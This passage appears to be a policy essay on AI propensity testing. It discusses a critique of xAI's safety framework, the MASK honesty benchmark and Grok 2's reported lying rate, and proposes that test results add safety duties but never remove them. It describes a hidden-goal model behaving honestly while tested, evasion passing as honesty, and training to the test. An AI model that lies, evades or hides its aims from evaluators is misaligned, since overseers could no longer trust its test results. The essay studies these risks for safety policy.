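*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that a bad requirement gives false assurance. MASK tests whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it has aims of its own. A model that secretly had such aims would have good reason to act honestly in the test. The test also counts dodging the question as not lying, so a developer could meet a limit on lying with a model that is evasive rather than honest. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in 14%, and the rest were evasions or similar responses. The post argues that no existing benchmark gives much evidence against catastrophic misalignment, and it favors methods such as alignment audits and controls that work even if the model is hostile.

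People who still want propensity requirements can answer that nobody will improve propensity measurements if nothing depends on them. There is little direct evidence for this. Romero and colleagues cite the EU Code as one reason to study propensities, which suggests that rules attract some research even when they make considering propensities optional. But a citation in an introduction doesn't prove that the Code caused the work.

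xAI's limit supports this side better than its critics allow. Because the company had published a number, anyone could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had missed it by more than 20 percentage points. Nobody outside OpenAI can make that comparison for GPT-6.1 Astra. But xAI released its model regardless and later dropped the number, so a self-imposed limit can expose a company without restraining it.

Both sides are right, but about different uses of a propensity test. The false assurance from a good score is harmful when it excuses a developer from precautions, as it can under a joint tier. A bad score is much more trustworthy because a well-behaved model has little reason to fake one. A rule could therefore let propensity tests add duties but never remove them. Strong models would keep the safeguards that their capabilities trigger, however well they scored. A weak model that failed a cheap test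 of 10,000 runs would need tighter permissions or more training before release.

This rule would place unnecessary duties on developers of strong, well-behaved models, because those models can't be told apart from strong models with rare lapses. Developers of weak models would also still be tempted to train to the test, since passing would spare them added duties. The tests that add duties should therefore include some that the developer has never seen.
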